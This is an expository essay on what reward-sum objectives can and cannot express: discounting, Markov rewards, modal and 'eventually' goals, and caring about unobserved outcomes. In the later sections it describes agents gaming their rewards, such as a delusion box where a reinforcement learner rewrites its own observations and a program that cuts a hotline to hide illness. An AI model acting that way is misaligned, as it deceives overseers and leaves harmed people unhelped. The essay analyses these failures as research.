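People who discount at different rates can make inconsistent joint plans even if nobody's values change. Suppose Alice multiplies the weight she gives an outcome by 0.5 for each day of delay, Carol multiplies hers by 0.9, and they average their weights. The joint weight falls to 0.70 after one day and 0.53 after two, so the daily factor rises from 0.70 to about 0.76, and later approaches 0.9. Because this factor changes, they will abandon plans just as Omar does if they recompute the average each day.

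Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a case with two goals in one person. Each day she either plays, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, which is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9:

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
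| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same table, so she plays again. She ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no memoryless reward can solve this problem in general. He assumes that each goal and the combined agent satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and keep their plans, and that the agent is indifferent whenever every goal is. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, the agent's value must then be a weighted sum of the goals' values, apart from a constant. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, neither of them zero, and the discount factors *γ*₁ and *γ*₂. Now compare two ways of continuing from tomorrow, after the same action today. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the differences between them for each goal,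 as valued tomorrow:

- Tomorrow, the agent values the difference at *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂.
- Today, it values the difference at *w*₁*γ*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*γ*₂*D*₂.
- If the agent is memoryless and keeps its plans, today's value must equal tomorrow's multiplied by a single factor *γ*.

For continuations that are equally good under the first goal, *D*₁ = 0, so *γ* = *γ*₂. For others that are equally good under the second goal, *γ* = *γ*₁. The two goals must therefore have the same discount factor, so the proof rules out any combination of goals with different discount factors.

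Letting the weights depend on the past fixes this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor, which requires remembering only one extra number per goal. After a day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working every day is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she goes to work as planned.

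But the first day's preferences now govern every later day. That is fine for someone who wants to stop procrastinating, but much less attractive if the later decision-makers are new generations or the student whose values have changed. Pitis therefore proposes *historical discounting*, in which the agent mixes the inherited weights with new ones at each step, so that old preferences gradually lose influence.

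In his example, the person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. With fully inherited weights, she plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 by her first-day standards. If she keeps 95% of the inherited weights at each step, she plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.163 by the same standards, about 1% less. With no inherited weights, she plays for the first five days, and the value drops to 2.635. The 95% rule breaks strict time consistency, but the loss is small, and she might well endorse letting her later values guide what she does.

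## Can a sum of rewards capture the course of a life or the freedom to do otherwise?

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that an expected sum of rewards can capture every goal. But in Pitis's example, a person sticks to her plans only by remembering something about the past, and an ordinary reward function does not take that past into account. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences an expected sum of rewards can represent.

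### One more axiom

They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, and add a fifth axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose Maya tosses a coin to decide between a week's holiday (heads) and a week's work (tails). She also has to make a dull train journey after one of the two results, and can choose which:

- Plan 1: on heads, the journey and then the holiday; on tails, just the work.
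- Plan 2: on heads, just the holiday; on tails, the journey and then the work.

Without discounting, the axiom requires Maya to be indifferent between the two plans. If the journey is worth −1, the holiday 10 and the work 2, both plans are worth 5.5. She breaks the axiom if she thinks the journey would spoil a holiday more than it would spoil a week at work. With discounting, the journey may shrink the difference in value between the holiday and the work by some factor *γ*, but it must shrink the difference between any two other futures by the same factor.

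Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when every step *t* has a reward *r*(*t*) and a discount factor *γ*(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*h*)

for every history *h* that could follow. Both numbers depend only on the step itself. If *γ*(*t*) is the same for every step, this is the usual discounted sum.

This result depends mainly on memorylessness, which requires that if Maya prefers one future to another, she still prefers it after any step *t*. Let *v*(*h*) be the utility of *t* followed by *h*. Since *t* doesn't change her ranking of what follows, *v* represents the same preferences over futures as *u*. Two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in scale and zero point, so *v* must equal *r* + *γu* for some numbers *r* and *γ*. The fifth axiom adds only that *γ* can't be above 1.

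Memorylessness also makes planning much easier. The best way to continue from a state is the same however the agent got there, so a planner can work backwards from the end and solve each state once. This is Richard Bellman's method, dynamic programming. With four actions on each of ten days, there are over a million possible sequences of actions, but if there are only 50 states, the method needs just 2,000 calculations.

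### Lives, debts and mourning

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares two lives with the same total well-being, one that starts badly and steadily improves and one that starts well and steadily gets worse. Most people would rather have the first. If the levels are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one life and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the other, a plain sum gives both lives 20, and discounting later years favours the declining life. Giving later years extra weight would favour the improving life, but it would also favour putting off every pleasure for as long as possible.

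Velleman thinks later events can change what earlier ones mean. Suppose a couple has ten unhappy years. They might divorce and each find happiness with somebody else, or work through their problems and become just as happy together. He thinks the second life is better because working through the bad years led to the good ones. A sceptic could reply that people who look back on a struggle with satisfaction have happier later years, so the two lives never contained equal total happiness.

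That reply is less convincing for gratitude. Suppose Noah can spend Saturday helping either Ines or Karim move house, with the same work and benefit either way. He wants to help whichever of them helped him last year. If that was Ines, the formula above requires *u*(help Ines) > *u*(help Karim), and if it was Karim, it requires the opposite. Grief has the same structure. A week of mourning is fitting after a friend's death and strange after an ordinary month, but a memoryless agent must rank it against a week of parties the same way in both cases.

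The obvious fix is to record the debt or the death in the state. A *reward machine* does this by changing its own state when certain events happen and using that state to help determine the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses the example of an agent in an office that earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three tasks in the right order. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward depend only on the present state again, so standard learning algorithms work.

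For Noah, the machine needs two states, "Ines helped" and "Karim helped". But if he has 20 friends and may or may not owe each of them a favour, it needs 2²⁰ states, about a million, and the planner has to solve the original problem in each state.

Evaluating the life of Velleman's couple may require the complete history. Bowling and colleagues' construction can handle that, because it sets each reward to the change in the whole history's utility. But the reward for the year of the reconciliation then includes the value that the reconciliation gives to the ten years before it. The rewards still add up correctly, but they no longer measure how well the couple's life is going at the time.

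### Caution and balance

Memorylessness also excludes some common attitudes to totals. Suppose Tom cares about work and family, and judges a plan by whichever of the two does worse. One plan gives him 10 units of work and none of family, a second gives the reverse, and a third gives 5 of each, so he prefers the third. If plans are scored by a weighted sum with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the third scores 5*w*₁ + 5*w*₂. This is the average of the other two scores, so the third plan can't beat both.

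Skalse and Abate prove that this limit is general. If an agent ranks policies by combining the expected totals of several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of those totals does. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot represent Tom's rule, lexical priority, ranking policies by how many goals reach a target, or maximising one good once another reaches a minimum. If Tom can gain one unit of either good each day, he has to remember which one he has less of.

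Their second theorem is about caution. Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of her total winnings, and she can take 5 for certain or an even chance of 11:

| Winnings so far | Utility if she takes 5 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | ½√11 ≈ 1.66 | Take 5 |
| 100 | √105 ≈ 10.25 | ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27 | Gamble |

A person's choice can depend on what she has already won. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only in scale and zero point. So no redesigned reward can have a total that is a curved function of the old one. But the theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, and a suitable reward can exist in an environment where paths branch and never rejoin, because each state identifies the path that led to it. That reward would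 fail in other environments.

An agent can be cautious in one way without remembering its past rewards. Suppose utility is 1 − *e*^(−*αG*), where *G* is the undiscounted total reward and *α* measures caution. If a step gives a reward of *x* and the rest of the history has utility *u*, the whole history has utility (1 − *e*^(−*αx*)) + *e*^(−*αx*)*u*. As long as no reward is negative, this has exactly the form that Bowling and colleagues' theorem requires, with a discount factor, *e*^(−*αx*), that depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate exclude it because they hold the discount factor fixed. But an investor with this utility, unlike most people, treats a given gamble the same way whether she is poor or rich.

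Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show that with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, Bellman's method can exactly optimise only linear and exponential utilities of the total reward. Tracking the total's whole probability distribution, as distributional reinforcement learning does, doesn't add any others. The method can calculate more than it can optimise. For example, it can find the variance of a given policy's total, but in general it can't find the policy with the best trade-off between average and variance.

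Discounting makes even exponential utility harder to handle, because it shrinks future payoffs and in effect makes the agent less cautious about them. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) develops learning algorithms for this case and reports that earlier methods mostly adjusted policies gradually, with no guarantee of finding the best policy that applies the same rule at every date.

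The investor's problem becomes solvable if the state includes her winnings so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this running total the agent's *stock*. After each reward, the agent adds the reward to its stock and divides the sum by the discount factor. If the daily factor is 0.9 and the agent starts with nothing and earns 9, its stock the next day is 10, because 9 today is worth as much as 10 tomorrow. The stock plus discounted future rewards always equals the original total, apart from a change of scale.

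When the state includes the stock, Bellman-style methods can optimise many objectives that depend on more than the average. These include avoiding the worst results and keeping several quantities near a target, as a body does with food and water. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and reach any score they requested within a range.

A change of scale doesn't affect the investor's square roots, but it does affect exponential utility, so an agent with that utility would also need to know the date. The larger problem is the number of states. If a problem has 100 states and the total can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the planner faces 100,000 combinations. Tom balances two such totals, and someone who balances three faces 100 billion combinations. Programs can find approximate solutions to problems of this size, but they lose the guarantee of an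 exact one.

Another approach keeps the state as it is and changes how the rewards are combined. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends Bellman's equations to quantities other than their sum that can be computed one reward at a time, such as the highest, lowest or average reward, or the variance. One could then judge a life by its worst day or by how steady it was.

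But being able to calculate a quantity step by step doesn't guarantee that one can optimise it that way. Suppose a person wants the smallest possible gap between her best and worst days. She has just had a day worth 10, and can follow it with either two days worth 0 or days worth 9 and 8. If she considers only the next two days, she will choose the two worth 0, because their gap is 0 rather than 1. With the first day included, the gaps are 10 and 2, so she has to remember that day to choose correctly.

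### What someone could have done

Amy spends the day reading in a library. The door may be unlocked, or somebody may have locked it without her noticing. She never tries to leave, so the same things happen either way. A reward that depends only on states and actions gives the same total in both cases, unless the state includes the lock.

Amartya Sen has argued since the 1980s that options we don't take can matter in themselves. Somebody who fasts may eat as little as somebody who is starving, but fasting means choosing not to eat when one could. Expected utility theory covers part of the value of an option. If there is a 10% chance that Amy will want to leave a room, and leaving would then be worth 20, an unlocked door adds 2 to her expected utility. If she is certain to stay, it adds nothing, and an agent that maximises only the sum of rewards would accept a locked door in return for any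 gain, however small. Somebody who values freedom for its own sake would refuse if the gain were too small.

Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's *transition function*, which determines what would follow each action in each state. Their example gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start. The same state may need a penalty in one environment and none in another, so no ordinary reward works in every environment.

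Adding "the door is unlocked" to Amy's state solves her case. But to specify "always be able to return" on a map with 10,000 junctions, the designer has to check every junction for a route back, and check again whenever a bridge closes. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to give an agent a task in an environment nobody has mapped. An agent that has to make the map itself risks getting stuck, because the surest way to find out whether it can climb out of a pit is to enter it.

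Someone also has to decide how likely the agent must be to get back before it counts as able to, because when events are partly random, it may have a 1% chance of getting back from almost anywhere. Sen's idea is even harder to put into numbers. He denies that freedom is simply the number of options, because three dreadful options don't give a person much freedom.

Modal tasks have practical uses too. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent trained in a simulation may be safer if it avoids both danger and states from which it could quickly reach danger, because the simulation may understate the risk. Algorithms already exist for some modal tasks, including several that try to limit an agent's side effects.

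### "Never" and "eventually"

Some values concern the whole of an endless future. Someone may want humanity never to die out, or want two hostile peoples to make peace eventually, no matter when. The AI researcher Abram Demski gives a simpler example in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. You get a utility of 10 for pressing a button on any day you like, but −10 if you never press it. The longer you wait, the more closely your history resembles one in which you never press it, but its utility stays at 10 however long you wait and drops to −10 only if you never press the button.

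No program can compute this utility function from a complete record of the days, because if you never pressed the button, the program would search forever for the day you did. Demski explains that a computable utility function has to be continuous, in the sense that Wyeth and Hutter require of their extended AIXI. After reading enough of the history, a program must be able to give an answer that the rest can barely change.

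The best policy for an agent facing Demski's button is to press it today. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with no best policy. Pressing for the first time on day *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*, which is 0.5 on day 2 and 0.99 on day 100. Waiting one more day always earns more, but never pressing earns 0. Continuity rules out such cases by guaranteeing that a best policy exists.

One could discount the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, pressing on day 10 and pressing on day 11 tie for best, but delay now lowers the reward's value, which it didn't before. Or one could accept any policy whose value is within 0.01 of the limit, such as pressing on day 100. This keeps the original value and drops only the requirement for a best policy.

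Goals like these also make learning difficult. Linear temporal logic is a formal language with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until", and an agent can aim to maximise the probability that a formula in it comes true. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that if a formula's truth depends on an unlimited future, no algorithm can guarantee learning a nearly optimal policy within an amount of practice set in advance without knowing the environment's probabilities.

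Suppose an agent must choose permanently between two rooms. In one, a prize arrives with probability *p* each day, and in the other it never arrives. If the goal is to get the prize eventually, the agent is certain to succeed in the first room and certain to fail in the second. Telling the rooms apart before choosing takes about 1/*p* days of practice, and *p* could be one in a million or far smaller, so no fixed amount of practice is enough. If the goal is instead to get the prize within 1,000 days and *p* is one in a million, the agent has only about a 0.1% chance of success even in the right room, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

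Yang and colleagues prove that every goal with a fixed time limit is learnable in their sense. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the guarantee to every uniformly continuous objective, meaning one whose value is almost completely determined by a history of some fixed length, whatever that history contains.

Demski would keep the jump and change the theory. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent evaluates propositions and doesn't need a utility for every complete history. It needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, and it can lower that probability after each day without a press. A reviewer of the post replies that this probability can be uncomputable. Suppose somebody picks a program at random and presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. One can follow this process day by day, but no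 algorithm can compute the probability that the program ever stops. Demski also concedes that the kind of agent he favours could put off a task forever while always believing that it would eventually do it.

### Which objectives express more?

Subramani and colleagues checked all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms to see whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Many pairs are incomparable, because each can express something the other can't:

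| Formalism | Something it can express | Something it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Doing tasks in a set order | "Eventually leave home" |
| Linear temporal logic | "Eventually leave home" | A strict ranking of three policies when nothing is random |
| Average reward over an endless future | How things go in the long run | Any difference that ends after a finite time |
| A function of one expected total | "At least a 50% chance of success, and more makes no difference" | Tom's concern for whichever good does worse |

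Reward machines cannot express the goal "eventually leave home" because a tiny change to a policy changes the score they give it only slightly. A person who leaves with any fixed probability above 0 each day, however small, will eventually go, while a person with a probability of 0 never will, so the goal requires very different scores for nearly identical policies. A fifth formalism, *regularised* reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends on the probabilities of the agent's actions, so it can reward unpredictability. Each of the five formalisms can express some ranking of policies that none of the other four can.

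A utility function over whole trajectories can express everything that reward machines and temporal logic can, but it can't express the 50% threshold, because if success is worth more than failure, a higher chance of success is always better.

A curved function of a single total is as expressive as a utility function over whole trajectories, if the function can be arbitrarily irregular. Suppose each step earns 1, 2 or 3, depending on what happens, and the discount factor is 0.1. A total of 1.321… then means that the steps earned 1, 3, 2, 1 and so on. If each kind of event earns a different reward, the total determines the entire history, and the function can assign that history any value. Such a function would be useless for learning, because two nearly equal totals could have completely different values.

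Even an arbitrary function from policies to numbers can't represent some lexical rankings, and general rankings based on several expected totals can't separate two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Only a direct ranking of all policies expresses everything, but writing one out means solving the problem by hand. To capture everything that can affect what happens, rankings based on several totals need one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 rewards for an environment with 100 states and four actions.

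Abel and Ho suggest that the field arguably chose its way of adding up rewards to make values easy to compute. The trade-off is still unclear for some ordinary goals. In their list of ways to specify a goal, they mark the computational advantages of *satisficing* (aiming for a result that is good enough) as unknown.

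## Can an agent care about suffering it never observes?

Recording a debt or a locked door in the state helps only if the agent finds out about it, and people also care about things they will never find out. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. She wants the person to live, which is different from wanting to hear that the person lived. AIXI can't make this distinction because it can care only about what reaches it through its percepts.

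### Repairing the pump or cutting the phone line

Suppose a program manages a village's water supply. Villagers phone a hotline when they fall ill, and the program loses one unit of utility for every call. A broken pump is making 50 people ill. The calls will stop if the program repairs the pump or if it cuts the phone line. It observes a silent phone in both cases, but the 50 people recover only if it repairs the pump.

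*P*(*o* | *π*) is the probability that policy *π* leads to the sequence of observations *o*. If utility depends only on observations, the expected utility of *π* is the sum of *P*(*o* | *π*)*u*(*o*) over all possible sequences. If each sequence is as likely after repairing the pump as after cutting the line, the two sums are equal for every function *u*, so no utility function over observations can make the program prefer the repair. If cutting the line also saves a little electricity, and the program can read the meter, it will cut the line.

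A designer could let utility depend on the program's actions too, and award points for repairing the pump. The program would then value repairing the pump even when the repair cured nobody, and it might break the pump to repair it again. Or the designer could send an inspector to every house and have the inspector supply the rewards. This works only while the inspector sees everything that matters and the program can't change the inspector's messages. The people who rate the output of language models rarely see everything that matters.

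### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could change their own observations. They add a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent. Each action now has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program that rewrites the environment's next observation before it reaches the agent. They consider four kinds of agent:

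- A reinforcement learner maximises its reward, so it sets the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations match a goal. It uses the box to produce the shortest sequence that matches.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation, so it has the box show something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The box can show it only what it has programmed itself, so it won't use the box consistently.

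The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain that the box works before using it. Let *p* be its probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get the highest reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box if *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower values. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

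This agent can change its reward and leave its other observations unchanged. If it ran the village's water supply, it could know exactly how many people were ill and still do nothing, so giving it more information wouldn't help. Curiosity wouldn't help either, because the knowledge-seeking agent pays attention to the world but may find an epidemic as interesting as a cure.

### Would people use the box?

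The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a similar choice in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and asked, "Should you plug into this machine for life?" He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Most people do refuse, but in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) suspected that the reason was *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer things as they are. He told students that they were already living in a machine because somebody had connected them by mistake. They could return to their real lives, or stay and have the memory of the conversation erased. He told some students that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and others that they were millionaires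 in Monaco.

De Brigard's version makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias may favor staying in it. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. People read about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. They had to say "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself".

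Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's choice still doesn't isolate whether reality matters, because the machine offers him a much more enjoyable life. Rowland ran a new version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill in their study, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine*.

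| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine or the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 people | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or live as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 82 people | The machine or reality for Boris, with more enjoyment in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 81 people | The machine or reality for Boris, with equal enjoyment | 10% |
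| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill | 53% |

Responses to the pill are weak evidence of how much people value reality. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so they don't lose touch with the world. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion. But the machine is the status quo in both 2010 versions, and far more people left it for Monaco than for prison. Rowland's explanation is that many people value both pleasure and reality, but give more weight to pleasure.

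The most relevant evidence is Rowland's own survey, in which 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose a real life over a simulated one that is the same from the inside. An agent whose utility depends only on its observations has to be indifferent between the two. The survey didn't let people answer that the choice made no difference, but it did ask for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The result doesn't show how strongly people prefer the real life, since even a slight preference would have decided their answer.

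These surveys were designed to study what makes a life good for the person living it, not concern for others. Participants were therefore told to ignore the effects on family and society, or were given a story in which nobody would need help. Some refused the machine anyway because, as one put it, "I have responsibilities to others". The encyclopedia counts such answers as a failure to accept the terms of the thought experiment. That makes sense in a debate about well-being, but the people who gave these answers hold the kind of value that a utility function over observations excludes.

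### Goals about the inferred world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes basing utility on what the agent infers about the world. As Hibbard writes, his dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. An agent of this kind uses its history of actions and observations to learn a model of the environment, and then calculates utility from the hidden states in that model. If the history *h* leaves several sequences of hidden states *z* possible, the agent averages over them:

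*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*) *u*(*h*, *z*).

With this patch, the water program estimates how many villagers are ill. Its model predicts that they will stay ill if it cuts the phone line, so it repairs the pump.

Hibbard tests the idea in an environment with three hidden variables, each of which is true or false. They are easier to picture as lamps:

- Lamp 2 shows what lamp 1 showed one step earlier.
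- Lamp 3 shows what lamp 2 showed one step earlier.
- Lamp 1 is on if exactly one of the other two was on one step earlier, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite.

The agent sees lamps 1 and 3. At each step, it gets a utility of 1 if it correctly guesses whether lamp 2 is on. It also has a delusion box, which it can use to set how the visible lamps appear to it.

During a training period, the agent can work out that a third lamp exists. The visible lamps usually repeat a seven-step cycle, but two lamps have only four combinations, so something else must keep track of the position in the cycle. If the agent uses the box for a few steps and then looks again, the cycle has usually carried on in the meantime, so whatever keeps track is outside the agent's view.

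Once it has learned the model, the agent leaves the box off. Without the box, it always knows the state of lamp 2, because it saw lamp 1 one step earlier. With the box on, it would have to predict lamp 1, and the 1% errors would add up. After 100 steps, its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time, and eventually they would be no better than chance.

The example suits the proposal unusually well because the agent's whole task is to guess a hidden fact, so better information always raises its utility. A program whose goal is to reduce illness gains from information only when it can act on that information. If it can do nothing for the villagers, it has no reason to keep the phone line open or to cut it. Hibbard adds that in an environment without randomness, an agent with a perfect model has no further need to observe anything.

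The patch also gives the designer a harder job. AIXI's designer doesn't have to describe what the rewards are for, while a model-based utility function has to refer to things in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. In the lamp example, the designer writes "the variable that I can't observe" and relies on the finished model containing exactly one. For a goal such as "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find the part of its model that corresponds to John Smith, and then his health. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps looking. A wrong model can also be dangerous, and Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* mentions somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

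### When the model changes

An agent that has matched its goal to something in its model may also lose that match when it adopts a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum theory, its new model may not contain atoms, and the goal would then no longer refer to anything. An agent whose goal is to reduce suffering would have the same problem if its old model contained people and animals and its new one contained only quantum fields.

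De Blanc works through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's method looks for a translation from the new model to the old one and another translation back. Either may use probabilities. Suppose the agent translates a cell of the new corridor into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts for the same step. The two models should also agree about what the agent sees in each cell. A program starts with random translations and improves them by small changes. The best result in ten runs was:

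| Cell in the new corridor | Cell in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the new second cell would get 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, and the method gives no way to determine whether the designer would have wanted that.

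De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models. The method also compares only how the models behave, so it would translate "suffering" into whatever plays the most similar role in the new model's predictions. That translation could be wrong if suffering is bad for reasons that have little to do with its role in predicting what the agent will see.

### Rewards on hidden states

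Kosoy's approach starts with a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The environment has hidden states, and the agent sees only observations. The reward depends on the hidden state, so the agent may never perceive the reward. Alice's reward would depend on whether the person in Africa lives.

The obvious way to handle such a reward is to replace it with an estimate. After each history of actions and observations, the agent calculates the average hidden reward given its initial beliefs and that history, the same kind of average as in Hibbard's formula. This leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, because averaging the estimates gives the same result as averaging the rewards. So a function of the agent's history *can* represent Alice's preferences, as long as the history includes her actions and the designer builds her initial beliefs into the function.

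But the estimate doesn't preserve regret, the agent's loss from not knowing the true environment at the start. Kosoy shows this with an example that has two actions, three hidden states and a single possible observation. The example can be pictured as two buttons and a creature that nobody can detect. One button puts the creature at ease for the next step, which gives a reward of 1, and the other hurts it, which gives 0. The agent thinks each button is equally likely to be the one that helps, and it sees the same blank screen whichever it presses. The reward at the start is ½.

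With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

| Reward used | Agent that doesn't know the buttons | Agent that knows them | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creature's actual state | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| The estimate | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't know the buttons expects ½ at every step, whatever it does, for a total of 5. One that knows them gets ½ and then 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5. Practice doesn't reduce the difference, because the screen never gives information. In the second row, the estimate is always ½, so the agent that knows the buttons scores no higher for helping the creature. The regret is zero and learning looks perfect, although the creature is no better off.

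### What an experiment could reveal

To rule out such cases, Kosoy attaches rewards to what she calls *instrumental states* instead of to labels such as "creature at ease". An instrumental state gives the probability of each possible series of observations, for every way the agent might act from now on. Two situations with all the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, so they must get the same reward.

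An *instrumental reward function* gives each of these states a number. It must be continuous, so the very distant future hardly matters. It must also be *affine*, which means that a half-and-half mixture of two states gets the average of their rewards. The agent could not distinguish such a mixture from a coin toss between the two states from its observations, and expected utility theory values the toss at the average.

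Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when some experiment could estimate it. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a rule that scores what the agent has done and seen by then. The scores must stay within fixed limits, and their average must equal the reward of the state in which the experiment *began*, although a single run can be wrong.

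In the village example, the experiment could be to send a nurse to every house and score the share of people who are well. The program's reward today is the score it would expect if it sent the nurse now, whether or not it sends her. Cutting the phone line doesn't raise the reward, because the nurse would still find 50 people ill.

The agent may also need to run the experiment only rarely. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control tools that bend scrap metal, while mice run around inside and disturb the work. Sounds from the box give only hints about what is happening. The machine can open a shutter to look, but opening it makes the tools thrash about and ruin the paperclips. It therefore has to test what the levers do while opening the shutter only occasionally. The paperclips it doesn't see still count towards its goal.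 A conservationist who wants birds to nest undisturbed has a similar problem if checking the nests frightens the birds away.

This approach avoids de Blanc's translation problem, because any model that predicts the agent's observations also predicts the results of its experiments. But the designer still has to work out which experiment to choose. If the designer knows what to reward in one model of the world, Kosoy suggests extending that to all other models by choosing the extension that the shortest computer program can describe, but leaves the details for later work.

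Kosoy proves that an agent can learn to pursue such rewards if it sees every state, even if it doesn't know what the states are worth. For instance, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but has to weigh some to find out whether gold is heavier. The theorem also requires that experiments finish within a limited average time and that the agent can recover from any mistake. The average loss per step then shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient, roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1 − *γ*. When rewards are visible, it shrinks faster, with the square root. With *γ* = 0.999999, the cube root is 1/100 and the square root is 1/1,000.

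Most suffering that nobody observes still counts under this approach. The suffering of a deer that dies alone in a forest counts if the agent could have put a camera there. The approach excludes suffering that no experiment could reveal, such as that of animals in a galaxy whose light will never reach us, or of a mind whose feelings affect nothing outside it. Kosoy compares caring about such things to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to anything else in the world.

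This comparison is fair for the monster, but less so for the distant animals. It is hard to see why their pain would matter less just because no signal from it can reach us. Someone who cares about them can keep ordinary hidden rewards and give up the guarantee of learning. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the left button is the kind one, she should press it every time, and her choice is reasonable even though she can never check it. So expected utility theory can represent this value, but requiring that the agent be able to learn what its actions achieve excludes it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead defines goals over the computations that the universe runs.

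Damage to the agent's own senses causes a further problem. If the water program permanently replaced all its future observations with a recording of a healthy village, no later experiment could reveal the sick people. The result would therefore be the same instrumental state as a village where everyone is well, and it would get the same reward. A delusion box that the program can switch off doesn't have this effect, because an experiment could begin by switching it off. The learning theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from anything it does.

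### After the agent's death

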